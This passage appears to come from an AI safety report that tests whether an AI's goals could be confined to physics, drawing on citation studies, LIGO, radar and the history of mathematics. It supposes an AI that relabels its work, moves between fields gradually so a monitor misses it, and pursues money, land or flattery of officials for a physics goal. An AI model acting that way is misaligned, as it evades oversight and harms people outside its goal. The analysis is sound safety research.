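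Part of this fall may be arithmetic. Physics journals' share of the scientific literature rose from about 4% in 1945 to about 10% after 1980, so they would receive more citations by chance alone. A field that receives 10% of citations by chance can score at most 10, even if it cites only itself, so a score of 11.1 would then be impossible.

The fall in the score from 11.1 in the 1950s to 7.0 in the 1990s doesn't show by itself that the boundary weakened, because the score also depends on the share of citations that chance would have sent to core physics. If that share was 6% in the 1950s and 10% in the 1990s, the proportion of core physics's citations that stayed within the core would have risen slightly, from 67% to 70%. If the share in the 1950s was 8% instead, the proportion would have fallen from 89% to 70%. A score of 7.0 is still far above chance, so physics kept a clear statistical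 boundary through the period.

### A second census

Battiston and colleagues repeated the count four years later with a longer list of journals and a newer version of the index.

| | 2015 census | 2019 census |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of data | 2012 | 2017 |
| Physics journals | 242 | 294 |
| Core physics papers | 2.4 million | 3.2 million |
| Physics papers in other journals | 3.2 million | 4.5 million |
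| Share outside physics journals | 57% | 58% |

The core grew by 0.8 million papers, partly because the data covered five more years of physics. Sinatra and colleagues found that the literature had been doubling every 18.7 years since 1970. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(5/18.7), or about 1.2, in five years, taking the core from 2.4 million papers to about 2.9 million. Later data therefore account for roughly 0.5 million of the additional papers, which leaves about 0.3 million for the 52 extra journals and changes in the index. This estimate is rough because some of the extra journals may have been new. But it suggests that the changes in the journal list and the index moved about a tenth of the new core across the boundary, even though much the same team was using much the same method.

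The share outside physics journals hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the two studies may not have applied the same test. The 3.2 million papers in the 2015 count had to pass two cutoffs, one for their references and one for the papers citing them. The rule in the 2019 study's supplement admits a paper that passes either one. In the 2015 data, 5.1 million papers outside physics journals passed at least one cutoff, so requiring only one would have added 1.9 million papers to physics.

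That is a problem for the requirement that competent judges agree, because both rules are reasonable and neither is a mistake about physics. An AI's makers could stipulate one and publish it, but they could not use the citation data to decide which.

### Boundaries inside physics

An engineer worried about weapons might want an AI to study all of physics except nuclear physics, which would require a boundary inside the field. From 1977 to 2015, the American Physical Society's journals marked such boundaries with a set of subject codes called the Physics and Astronomy Classification Scheme. The scheme had ten main fields, each with many subdivisions, and a paper could carry several codes.

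In *The evolution of knowledge within and across fields in modern physics* (2020), Sun and Latora examined about 436,000 papers published in these journals between 1985 and 2015. For each field, they calculated the share of papers that also had a code from another field.

| Field | Papers that also belong to another field |
|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 42% |
| Particle physics | 44% |
| Condensed matter: electronic, magnetic and optical properties | 46% |
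| Gases and plasmas | 62% |
| Atomic and molecular physics | 64% |
| General physics | 76% |
| Condensed matter: structure, mechanics and heat | 78% |
| Astronomy and geophysics | 78% |
| Electromagnetism, optics and classical mechanics | 79% |
| Interdisciplinary physics | 89% |

Some of this overlap arises because the scheme gave condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, two main codes, so a paper with both counts as belonging to two fields. But Battiston and colleagues studied 135,877 physicists and found that 63% worked in two or more subfields, even with condensed matter counted as one subfield.

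Nuclear physics has the clearest boundary in the table, which would help an engineer who wanted to exclude it from an AI's goals. But 42% of nuclear papers also belong to other areas, and she would have to decide whether to exclude those too. Excluding them would cost the AI some particle physics and astrophysics, while allowing them would leave much of nuclear physics open to it. She would also have to find out which nuclear papers could help someone build a weapon, because the codes describe only a paper's subject.

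Sinatra and colleagues likewise found nuclear physics unusually self-contained. Its papers cited their own subfield 23 times as often as chance would predict, compared with about 4 times for the largest subfields. Small subfields tend to score higher on this measure because chance predicts fewer citations to them. A subfield that makes up 2% of physics and sends half its citations to itself scores 25, while one that makes up 12.5% and does the same scores 4. But the largest subfields also cited nuclear physics up to seven times less often than chance would predict, and its small size does not explain that.

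### How the subfields moved

The boundaries inside physics changed while the codes were in use. In *The evolution of interdisciplinarity in physics research*, Pan, Sinha and colleagues (2012) mapped the codes for each year from 1985 to 2009, connecting two codes whenever the same paper carried both. By 2009 the map had 874 codes. Connections became more common over the period, and those between distant branches of physics increased proportionally more than those between close neighbours.

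Pan and colleagues found the centre of each map by repeatedly removing the codes with the fewest connections, which left the most central codes until last. Condensed matter and general physics stayed in the centre throughout. Interdisciplinary physics, which includes biological physics, moved towards the centre, and nuclear physics moved towards the edge.

In a typical year, between 5% and 15% of the codes were new or had disappeared. If a fixed list of permitted codes lost 10% of its entries every year, about 35% would be left after ten years. Mainstream physics would lose fewer, because codes near the centre lasted longer than those at the edge. Editors also replaced some heavily used codes with new ones that had similar connections, so the research continued under another label. Most of the new codes, however, represented new subfields. An AI limited to the 1985 list would have had no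 instructions about these subfields, and since the journals stopped using the scheme after 2015, nobody would now be labelling papers in them for the AI.

Researchers disagree about whether physics as a whole became more interdisciplinary. Sun and Latora found that citations between the main fields became more even, which supports Pan and colleagues. But Thurner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The role of mainstreamness and interdisciplinarity for the relevance of scientific papers*, grouped papers in the same family of journals by the references they shared, and found that the proportion of interdisciplinary papers had stayed constant over recent decades while the proportion of mainstream papers had risen. The findings may differ because authors became more willing to give a paper a second code without reading much more widely. Declared connections clearly increased, but there is weaker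 evidence that physicists' work became less specialised.

### Contact between the sciences since 2000

Studies of science as a whole from 2025 and 2026 also give a mixed picture. In *The conservative turn in science*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) classified 816 million citations among 56 million papers from 1960 to 2025. Each paper could belong to up to three of 252 subfields, so a paper could partly overlap with one it cites, as when a paper on optics and neuroscience cites one on neuroscience and statistics.

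Citations between papers with no subfield in common fell from 50–60% of the total to 20–30%. Citations between papers that shared some subfields, but each had at least one the other lacked, rose from 20–40% to 50–60%. Nearly every pair of subfields is now connected, though most of the connections are weak. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a retreat from bold combinations of distant ideas. The same figures suggest that an AI confined to one science would usually leave it through a subject shared with a neighbouring field. A monitor looking for a sudden jump from physics to psychology might miss an AI that got there through the physics of neurons, because each step would look like ordinary research.

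Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, looked instead at how papers are reused. They identified citations in which a later paper cites a work but cites neither that work's references nor other papers that cite it. This tends to happen when someone borrows a tool or method without taking up the research around it. On average, such citations made up about 40% of a paper's citations in 1950, 21% in 1990 and 38% in 2024. Fang and Evans conclude that the boundaries between disciplines strengthened until about 1990 and that ideas then began to move between fields more freely.

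The date of the change is uncertain. When Fang and Evans included papers with no recorded references, it moved to about 2010. Much of the later rise also came from the growing number of reviews, datasets and software tools, which people in many fields can use. Still, an engineer in 1990 with these figures for the previous 40 years would have had reason to expect the boundaries between sciences to keep strengthening.

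Zhang and colleagues found that direct links between unrelated subfields had become less common, while Fang and Evans found more borrowing from distant areas. Both could be right despite the apparent conflict, because the studies measure different things. Neither shows that fields are disappearing. *How Does Research Evolve* (2026) reports that even closely related parts of AI research remain distinct. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers in machine learning, computer vision and language processing cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. If the three communities were the same size, the highest possible ratio would be 3.

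### Hopfield's network

Sinatra and colleagues counted John Hopfield's 1982 paper on neural networks, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as physics. Hopfield was a physicist who had worked on crystals and then on biological molecules such as haemoglobin. In the paper, he describes a network of simple units that can store a pattern and recover it from a damaged copy.

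Each unit has the value +1 or −1, much as the spin of an atom in a simple model of a magnet points up or down. Every pair of units has a connection, which is positive if the two should match and negative if they should differ. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1) in a network of three units, we set the connection between units 1 and 2 to +1 and the other two connections to −1. The network has an energy, as a magnet does:

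E = −(J₁₂s₁s₂ + J₁₃s₁s₃ + J₂₃s₂s₃)

Here s₁ is the value of unit 1, J₁₂ is the connection between units 1 and 2, and so on. If the network starts from (+1, −1, −1), a copy of the pattern with an error in unit 2, its energy is 1. Unit 2 multiplies the value of each other unit by its connection to that unit and adds the results: (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2. The total is positive, so unit 2 changes to +1. The network has now recovered the stored pattern, and its energy has fallen to −3, which no further change would lower.

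In *Moving boundaries*, an appreciation of Hopfield, fellow physicist Bialek (2024) explains why Hopfield's network model interested people who studied magnets. Hopfield estimated that a network of N units could store about 0.15N random patterns, or about 15 for 100 units. Physicists then used the mathematics of disordered magnets to show that recall in very large networks fails abruptly when the number of stored patterns exceeds a certain limit, in the same way that a material changes phase.

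In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible (*They trained artificial neural networks using physics*). Hinton had moved from experimental psychology to artificial intelligence. He built on Hopfield's network to make the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of its training examples. In its scientific background to the prize, the Academy wrote that with neural networks "the boundaries of physics are extended".

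The citation method had therefore placed Hopfield's paper in physics nine years before the Academy honoured it. This is some evidence that different ways of drawing the boundary can agree. But an AI in 1982 could not have used either one to classify the paper, because nobody had yet cited it and the prize was 42 years away.

Physicists also had reasons to welcome a broad definition. Sinatra and her colleagues worked at a centre for network research, and they mention network science as one of the newer subjects that are hard to fit within the old definition of physics. The chief executive of the American Institute of Physics said that the prize "celebrates interdisciplinarity" (AIP, 2024). Gieryn studied claims of this sort, which can be both sincere and useful to the people making them.

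When Bialek asked Hopfield how he had decided to change fields, Hopfield answered that he had kept doing the same things "and the fields moved past me". When Hopfield began to study living systems, many physicists thought such systems were too messy for physics. The preprint server where physicists post new papers has since added a category for "disordered systems and neural networks". An AI with Hopfield's interests could have started outside physics and ended up inside it without changing its goals.

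Hopfield's definition of physics does not exclude any subject. *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) quotes a memoir in which he wrote that, for him, physics "was not subject matter". Atoms, his bicycle and the washing machine were incidental to the central idea, which was that one could take anything apart, experiment on it and arrive at a quantitative understanding. He later called his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view*. This definition explains well how one physicist could work on crystals, haemoglobin and memory. But an AI that adopted it could study voters with the same attitude, so the definition fails the requirement of excluding the outcomes people fear.

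### AI research as physics

Some research on AI counts as physics by the standard of the 2024 prize, so it falls within the goals of an AI that cares only about physics. Bialek describes a line of work from Hopfield's network through the Boltzmann machine to the deep networks of the 2010s. He says that large language models are very far from those early systems but still connected to them. In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov changed the energy formula so that a network could store far more patterns, and researchers have since linked such networks to the transformer, the design behind language models. Bialek also says that why neural networks work so well is a question for his own field, biological physics.

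A physics AI could therefore want to understand systems like itself for the sake of physics, and that understanding might enable it to make a more capable one. The physics limit would not rule this out, even if a laboratory had chosen it partly for that purpose.

The citation method is stricter than the prize because it classifies each paper separately. Counting Hopfield's paper as physics does not make everything that followed from it physics. Much of today's machine learning would probably not count, because its authors mostly cite one another. But authors choose their own references, so an AI that wanted to work on neural networks could truthfully describe the work in the language of statistical physics and cite the physics that supports it. The boundary is therefore not firm, because the AI could move its work across it by writing a different paper.

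The laboratory could instead exclude AI research by name. It would then have to separate neural networks from magnets. Bialek points out that Hopfield's network is a kind of spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet that physicists study for its own sake. A ban on the equations would exclude part of the physics of magnets. If the ban covered only their use in computing, the AI could still work out how many patterns such a magnet can store.

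## How instruments, engineering and mathematics are drawn into physics

Citation records show which papers physicists read, but they omit much of the work behind a result in physics. An experimenter may need help from a glassmaker, a surveyor and a senator before she can measure anything. A question can therefore belong wholly to physics while most of the work of answering it belongs to other fields. Physicists usually lose interest in that work once they have their answer, but sometimes they stay interested and it becomes part of physics.

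### Detectors and the people who build them

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison traces the history of the machines that physicists use to study subatomic particles. He writes that at the start of the twentieth century, a physicist usually worked alone with apparatus on a benchtop. Later experiments could be larger than a city block, and the physicists who ran them also programmed computers, worked with industry, coordinated engineers and played politics.

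According to a review in Harvard Magazine, the book's title refers to two traditions of building detectors. "Image" detectors make particle collisions visible. In a bubble chamber, for example, a charged particle crosses liquid hydrogen that is ready to boil and leaves a trail of bubbles, which a camera photographs. "Logic" detectors, such as the Geiger counter, register that a particle has passed but do not show its path.

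A large bubble chamber needs a lot of liquid hydrogen. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison recalls that the physicist Luis Alvarez knew how to switch a hydrogen liquefier from supplying H-bombs at the Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific to supplying bubble chambers at Berkeley. A rule that permitted or banned the liquefier could not have allowed one use while preventing the other.

Galison's *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book, describes theory, experiment and instrument making in physics as separate subcultures with their own journals and conferences. Few people move between them. Particle physicists admire Enrico Fermi partly because he excelled at both theory and experiment, which hardly anyone has done since.

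### Radar and the trading zone

These groups often mean different things by the same word, so Galison asked how they manage to cooperate. He found a model in anthropological work on Colombia's Cauca Valley, where some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners did not believe this, but the two sides could still agree on the price of eggs. Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups agree on how to exchange things without agreeing on what those things mean.

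His main example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar during the Second World War. It opened in late 1940 and eventually employed 3,900 people. Physicists sat beside engineers, including one who had recorded sound for the film company MGM.

The theorist Julian Schwinger worked there on microwave circuits. Ordinary circuit theory fails for microwaves because their wavelength is about the size of the components, so the energy radiates away. Maxwell's equations, which describe the electric and magnetic fields at every point, still apply, but solving them afresh for every junction in a radar set was impractical. The engineers only needed to know what would come out of a junction when a given signal went in. So Schwinger represented each junction by an "equivalent circuit" of ordinary components that would behave the same way from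 outside, with a few numbers summarizing everything that happened inside.

After the war, Schwinger treated the electron similarly. The quantum theory of electrons and light involves processes at energies far beyond any experiment. He gathered their effects into a few parameters and concentrated on measurable quantities, a method known as renormalisation. He later said that his radar work had led him to this approach. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who developed a similar theory in Japan, had also worked on radar. But Richard Feynman reached an equivalent theory after working on the atomic bomb during the war, so radar work was evidently not necessary for developing it.

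Engineering changed how physicists worked on one of their central problems, but it didn't change the boundary of physics, since the theory of the electron was part of physics both before and after the war. Limiting an AI's knowledge to exclude engineering could deprive it of ideas that are useful in physics.

Physicists and engineers at the radar laboratory also developed a shared shorthand, which Galison compares to a pidgin, a simplified language that people use for trade. When children grow up speaking a pidgin, it develops into a full language, called a creole. After the war, universities taught courses in the radar techniques, and students could grow up in "microwave electronics" without belonging to theoretical physics or traditional radio engineering.

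### A hiss in a telephone company's antenna

The physicist Robert Dicke invented a sensitive microwave receiver at the radar laboratory. In 1964 his group at Princeton was building one to search for faint radiation left over from a hot early universe.

Elsewhere in New Jersey, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, were preparing an antenna for radio astronomy. Bell Laboratories had built it to receive signals bounced off a balloon satellite. The antenna picked up more noise than they could explain, equivalent to the glow of something 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. They pointed it at New York City, taped over its joints and cleaned out the droppings of two pigeons, but the noise remained and was the same in every direction. Then they heard about the work at Princeton. The noise was the radiation that Dicke was looking for, now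 known as the cosmic microwave background, and in 1978 they shared in the Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering it.

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson titled their 1965 paper "A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s" and left the cosmology to a companion paper from Princeton. Four years earlier, Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had measured about three degrees more noise in the same antenna than he could account for. The excess was within his margin of error, and he did not pursue it.

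The same three degrees of antenna noise were a discrepancy in an engineer's measurements in 1961 and evidence about the origin of the universe in 1965. Penzias and Wilson always meant to do astronomy, but someone judging which field their work belonged to would probably have classed scrubbing the antenna as maintenance. The requirement that a boundary be decidable is hard to meet in such cases because an AI confined to physics would have had to decide whether the noise was worth months of work before anyone knew what it was.

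### What it took to detect one gravitational wave

Einstein's theory of gravitation predicts that accelerating masses send out waves that stretch space in one direction and squeeze it in another. In 1972 Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out how to detect these waves with light, in a progress report from the successor to MIT's wartime radar laboratory. A laser beam splits in two, and each half travels down its own long arm, reflects from a mirror and returns. The two halves nearly cancel when they meet. If a passing wave makes one arm longer than the other, they cancel less completely and more light reaches a detector.

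The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, has two such instruments, in Washington State and Louisiana. On 14 September 2015 both recorded a wave from two black holes that had merged about 1.3 billion light years away. At its peak the wave changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹. Each arm is 4,000 metres long, so the difference between the arms was about

4,000 m × 10⁻²¹ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

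or roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Almost everything else at the site moves more than that.

| What the detection needed | Figures | Would a reasonable judge call it physics? |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction of the wave | Two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses | Yes |
| Steady light | A 20-watt beam, built up to 100 kilowatts in each arm | Yes |
| Quiet mirrors | 40 kg of pure glass each, hung on glass fibres 0.4 mm thick | Partly; also materials science |
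| Data analysis | Comparison with about 250,000 calculated waveforms | Partly; also statistics and computing |
| Still ground | Shaking reduced more than ten billion times at frequencies above 10 hertz | Partly; also seismology and mechanical engineering |
| Empty tubes | About 10,000 cubic metres at each site, at roughly a trillionth of atmospheric pressure | Mostly not; vacuum and civil engineering |
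| Land | Two sites 3,000 km apart, so that local disturbances would not affect both | No |
| Money | About $1.1 billion over four decades | No |

The cases in the middle of the table are hard for the judge. Heat makes the atoms in a mirror's coating jostle, which moves the reflecting surface. Calculating that movement is physics, but producing a better coating is a manufacturer's job, and the same person may do some of each in one afternoon. The cases further down are easier. The Earth's surface curves by about a metre over the length of an arm, so the builders had to lay the foundations straight instead of level. Few people would call that work physics, even though the light would not have reached the mirrors without it.

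The last two rows are even clearer. The Washington instrument stands on the Hanford reservation, where the US government once made plutonium for bombs. The Louisiana instrument stands in a pine forest, where nearby logging shook the ground so much in the early years that the instrument could hardly operate during the day. Rochus Vogt, who directed the project, lobbied Congress for funding, while some astronomers objected to its cost and to the word "observatory" in its name.

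A reasonable judge would therefore say that physics ends somewhere between the mirrors and the foundations, but could not say exactly where. Misclassifying a mirror coating would do little harm, and land and money, where people would most want an AI to stop, are the easiest cases to decide. But the detection needed everything in the table, including the items that nobody calls physics.

Ground movement, one of the rows, later became a research subject for LIGO's physicists, who had first studied it in order to cancel it. An earthquake also shifts a great mass of rock, which alters gravity far away before the slower seismic waves arrive. In 2016 a team of seismologists and gravitational-wave researchers reported signs of this effect in records of the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan. They hoped it could lead to earlier earthquake warnings, a goal unrelated to the study of black holes.

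### Instruments with no home field

LIGO's builders made an instrument for one purpose, but other instrument makers design for as many purposes as possible. In *The transverse science and technology culture*, Shinn and Joerges (2002) give the example of the American physicist Jesse Beams. For his doctorate, finished in 1924, Beams had to time how quickly atoms absorb light. He built a rapidly rotating device to measure the very short intervals, and found the device more interesting than the atoms.

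Beams spent the next decades making things spin faster. He gave his rotor a flexible shaft so that it could balance itself, then put it in a vacuum to remove air friction, and finally hung it from a magnet so that it needed no shaft. Biologists used his ultracentrifuges to study viruses. Engineers used them in work on jet propulsion and the strength of thin films, and physicists used versions of them to measure the pressure of light and the strength of gravity. He also built centrifuges to separate isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and the wartime atomic bomb project tested them.

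Shinn and Joerges call such instruments "generic", meaning that the maker offers a basic design and each group of users adapts the parts it needs. Beams chaired a university physics department, but he also worked for at least eleven other organisations, including firms and the military. His work appeared mostly in instrument journals and unpublished reports. An AI with his interests would be hard to assign to any one field.

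His centrifuge also shows that a project's purpose may be a poor guide to its consequences. A rotor improved for measuring gravity could also be better at enriching uranium. An AI that cared only about gravity would not want to help make a bomb, but someone who read its design might. In this case, the boundary between physics and other fields does not meet the requirement that the feared outcomes fall outside physics.

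### Tools, adopted problems and mergers

Physicists are using a neighbouring field as a tool if they would drop it once they no longer needed it for their measurement. LIGO's builders, for example, cared about straight foundations only because light travels in straight lines. Using a field this way takes physicists outside physics without changing where its boundary lies.

Physicists have adopted a problem from a neighbouring field if they would keep working on it even if their original question no longer required it. The gravity signals of earthquakes are one example. Adopting such a problem moves the boundary of physics outwards, but earthquakes remain part of seismology, so the two fields now overlap.

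Two fields merge, at least in part, when students train in the combination and no longer think of themselves as coming from just one of the original fields. Microwave electronics began this way. A merger also moves boundaries, but its effect on physics depends on how people classify the new field. Physics gains some engineering if they treat the field as a branch of physics, but may lose some territory if they treat it as independent.

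For an AI whose goals follow whatever counts as physics, adoption and merger would add new final goals, while tool use would add only instrumental ones. An observer may not be able to tell which kind of goal the AI has while the work is going on, because a physicist who needs to understand ground motion and one who has come to value seismology for its own sake will both read about earthquakes. In a grid experiment, researchers removed the door to see whether a language model still went for the key. A similar test here would be to give the AI a perfectly still laboratory and see whether it kept studying earthquakes.

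Some ideas can't be assigned to a single field. Galison discusses a rule for setting two distant clocks. Suppose a signal takes two millionths of a second to travel from clock A to clock B and back. If A sends a signal at noon, B should be set to one millionth of a second past noon when the signal arrives. French military geographers used this procedure to make maps, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who worked with the Paris Bureau of Longitude, used it in both his physics and his philosophy of time. Einstein built his 1905 theory of relativity on a similar rule.

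Galison compares the clock rule to Times Square, which is on Broadway, Seventh Avenue and Forty-second Street, and he denies that the rule belongs to any one of the three subjects alone. His comparison seems right, and it makes "only physics" an ambiguous instruction. The instruction could permit whatever belongs to physics, which would allow the clock rule and the map-making along with it, or it could forbid whatever also belongs to another field, which would leave the AI without the definition of simultaneity.

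### Physicists who turned to mathematicians

Mathematics has been a tool of physics for centuries. In the 1980s, string theorists and some other physicists came to depend on it in another way, as they worked on ideas that no available experiment could test. According to Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), they had found a new "experimental community" in mathematicians, who could at least tell them whether their statements about mathematical structures were true.

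Physicists contributed a good deal to mathematics in return. In the 1980s Vaughan Jones discovered a formula that can be calculated from a drawing of a knot and stays the same however one pulls the string. The physicist Edward Witten explained and extended it with quantum field theory, using methods that mathematicians could not yet justify. Witten received a Fields Medal in 1990.

The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn welcomed such speculation but wanted to keep it separate from proved results. They argued that proof serves mathematics as experiment serves physics, and that a field suffers if nobody knows which of its results are reliable. The Italian school of algebraic geometry, for example, collapsed after a generation of brilliant but loose work. Jaffe also recalled that in 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians announced a result that he and his colleagues had been trying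 to prove. When no proof had been published after two years, his group went back to the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. The Russians later retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work in the title or abstract, write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and leave a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof. They called the speculative work "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics.

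The journal that published the proposal invited replies, which appeared as *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994). Atiyah agreed that readers should know what has been proved, but he found the proposal's tone authoritarian and thought that new ideas need a "buccaneering style" at first. Armand Borel rejected any division of mathematics into a part with proofs and a part without. Karen Uhlenbeck pointed out that applied mathematics, a much larger field, already used mathematics speculatively. Benoit Mandelbrot accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting a police state, and wrote that "the best borders are open borders". Saunders Mac Lane wanted mathematicians to copy less from physics, which he thought was in serious trouble, and he cited the plan for an "expensive LIGO" as one sign of this.

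Albert Schwarz, who worked in both mathematics and physics, replied that string theorists do not become mathematicians by using difficult mathematics or even by contributing to it, because they have "the same goal and the same psychology" as other theoretical physicists. In his view, they use mathematics to explain nature. Jaffe and Quinn had concluded from the theorists' daily work that they were doing mathematics. Both descriptions fit the facts, so competent judges who knew the work well disagreed about the boundary. Schwarz also accepted that some papers belong to both subjects.

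His criterion suits a limit on an AI's goals because it classifies work by aim rather than method. On his account, an AI could spend decades on knot theory and remain a physicist, as long as it ultimately aimed to explain particles. But nobody could confirm that aim from its papers, and it might never get as far as explaining particles.

William Thurston, whose work Jaffe and Quinn had used as a warning, questioned the whole scale from speculation to proof. As Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), saw it, mathematicians produce human understanding, of which theorems are only a part. This is close to what the Fields medallists wrote in 2026. He half-seriously defined mathematics as the smallest subject that meets these conditions:

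1. It includes the whole numbers and the geometry of flat figures and solids.
2. It is what mathematicians study.
3. Mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of it.

Thurston's definition of mathematics expands from something everybody accepts, much as the citation method expanded from physics journals, but it has no cutoff. If mathematicians take up a problem from physics and understand it better, the problem becomes mathematics. Thurston approved of this because the subject changes to reflect how people think. His definition was never meant as a boundary for an AI, and it would be a poor one because it isn't stable.

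Jaffe and Quinn explained in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that their rules were for mathematicians and for physicists who wanted their work to count as mathematics, not for physicists doing physics. A physicist could therefore avoid the rules by not claiming that the work was mathematics.

The boundary they wanted between proved and unproved results is better than most others in this debate. A computer can now check a proof written in a formal language, and an AI cannot make a faulty proof valid by describing it differently. For formal proofs, at least, the boundary is decidable, agreed and firm. But it separates reliable statements from unreliable ones whatever their subject, so a theorem about how to manipulate an election would be on the permitted side.

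### Citations among physics, mathematics and computer science

These episodes involve famous people, who may not be typical. In *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, Hazra, Singh and colleagues (2019) traced which fields cited which in more than 1.2 million papers that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists had posted on a preprint server by 2017.

In the data for 1995–1999, physics and mathematics exchanged citations only with each other. From 2000 to 2004, a few physics papers cited computer science. Computer scientists began to cite physics and mathematics in 2005–2009, at first citing physics more. Mathematicians began to cite computer science in 2010–2014, and by 2015–2017 they and the physicists were citing it about equally. The early figures deserve little weight, because only 86 computer science papers from 1995–1999 had enough traceable references to include.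 The fields may have had plenty of contact that the server did not record.

*Modeling interdisciplinary interactions among Physics, Mathematics & Computer Science* (Hazra, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same collection, reports how many citations stayed within each field. Physics supplied about 65% of the papers, so if physicists had cited papers from the three fields at random, about 35% of their citations would have gone to the other two. Only 2.9% did, which is about 8% of the share expected by chance. The last column of this table gives the same rough calculation for each field.

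| Field | Papers | Citations that stayed in the field | Citations to the other two fields, as a share of what chance would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 804,360 | 97.1% | 8% |
| Mathematics | 284,540 | 89.5% | 14% |
| Computer science | 141,662 | 84.1% | 18% |

Physics was the most self-contained of the three on both measures. This is good evidence for a stable boundary, but only between kinds of paper. The researchers could match a reference only if the cited paper was also on the server. The people who did the founding work for LIGO posted nothing there, and physicists do not usually cite a tool that works. Citations are therefore better evidence of mergers and adopted problems than of tools.

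The small share of citations that crossed between fields went mostly to particular subfields. About half of the citations from mathematics to physics went to mathematical physics, which the server also lists under mathematics, so much of the exchange between the two fields took place in an area they already shared. Computer scientists who cited physics mostly cited quantum physics, because of quantum computing. Adak, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Mining the online infosphere* that physicists who cited computer science at first mostly cited information theory, and later moved on to machine learning and the study of social networks.

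The server has a physics category called "Physics and Society", and Hazra and colleagues found that its papers interacted mostly with computer science papers on social and information networks. An AI that stayed within physics as the server defines it could study how opinions spread through a population, which is worrying if the AI is supposed to know little about people.

### Why trade has not dissolved the boundary

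Galison's own conclusion favours stability. He thinks physics is strong because its traditions cooperate "without homogenization". When quantum mechanics overturned existing theory in 1926–27, experimenters carried on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before, and theorists on both sides of the change could make sense of their results. He compares this to a brick wall with staggered joints, so that no crack runs straight through.

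Trade of this kind depends on the partners remaining different. Marcovich and Shinn, in *Regimes of science production and diffusion*, call differentiation and interaction "two sides of the same coin". A contractor can pour LIGO's foundations without believing in gravitational waves, as long as he and the physicists agree on how straight the foundations must be. The planners of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, expected theorists and experimenters to stay distinct. They proposed a separate centre for theory, and the laboratory brought the two groups together in a joint seminar every Friday. Beams and instrument makers like him also sometimes closed themselves off, to protect long projects from customers who wanted quick results.

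This is a persuasive argument that fields can trade without merging. The radar laboratory brought physicists and engineers together for five years, and afterwards most of them were still recognisably physicists or engineers. But much of Galison's evidence concerns theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, who are all inside physics or close to it, so it gives less guidance about where physics as a whole stops.

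He also claims only "quasi-stability", meaning that the changes in any one period are small compared with what stays the same. His example is a university that began as a seminary, became a private teaching college and ended as a research institution. People can reasonably call it the same university, but a donor who had left it money to train priests might still feel cheated. The makers of an AI confined to "physics" would be in much the same position if they expected the word to keep its original scope.

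The theorist, the glassmaker and the contractor are also different people, and each knows only part of the job. An AI might be able to do all of their work, in which case it would not need to trade with other specialists. It would know as much about the ground and the glass as about the black holes, and no division of labour would keep its interests separate.

An AI's makers could divide the work among separate systems, as people do, and let the systems exchange only measurements and specifications. They would have to enforce that limit for as long as the project ran, because a limited exchange can grow into a shared field. The physicists and engineers at the radar laboratory began with a few shared terms, and within a decade their students had a field of their own.

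## Why a goal inside physics has means and effects outside it

LIGO's physicists needed land and about a billion dollars to measure gravitational waves, a goal wholly within physics. An AI with the same goal would also need land and money, and limiting its goals to physics would not stop it from trying to get them. Such a limit restricts only what the AI wants for its own sake, not the means it uses or the effects its work has on everyone else.

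### What a goal limit leaves open

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number. Let x stand for the facts of physics in an outcome and y for everything else, such as who is in government and whether the hospitals have electricity. A perfect goal limit makes U depend on x alone. The agent then looks through all the actions open to it and picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

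E[U | a] = Σ P(x | a) U(x)

Here P(x | a) is the probability of x if the agent does a, and the sum covers every way x could turn out.

The limit changes only U. The AI can still choose any email it is able to send, and P(x | a) includes every way an action could affect x, including through the minister's office. If flattering the minister makes a new accelerator more likely, flattery gets a higher score. Because y is missing from U, the AI gives no weight to what happens to the minister or the hospitals, and would give up any amount of y for the smallest gain in x. The AI has no stake in politics, as supporters of the proposal hoped, but its indifference gives it no reason to leave politics alone.

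A goal that depends only on the facts of physics would also give an AI no reason to act. A particle's mass, for example, is the same whatever the AI does, but the AI can change whether anybody has measured it. The AI's makers must therefore give it a goal about a record of some kind, such as a number in a computer or the knowledge in people's heads, and such a goal is no longer only about the laws of nature.

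*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) defines two kinds of goal. A goal is "consequentialist" if, once we know how the world turned out, learning what the agent did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A digit that the AI got by bribery counts as much as one it got by patience. A goal is a constraint, such as "never bribe anyone", if, once we know what the agent did, learning the outcome tells us almost nothing more about whether it complied.

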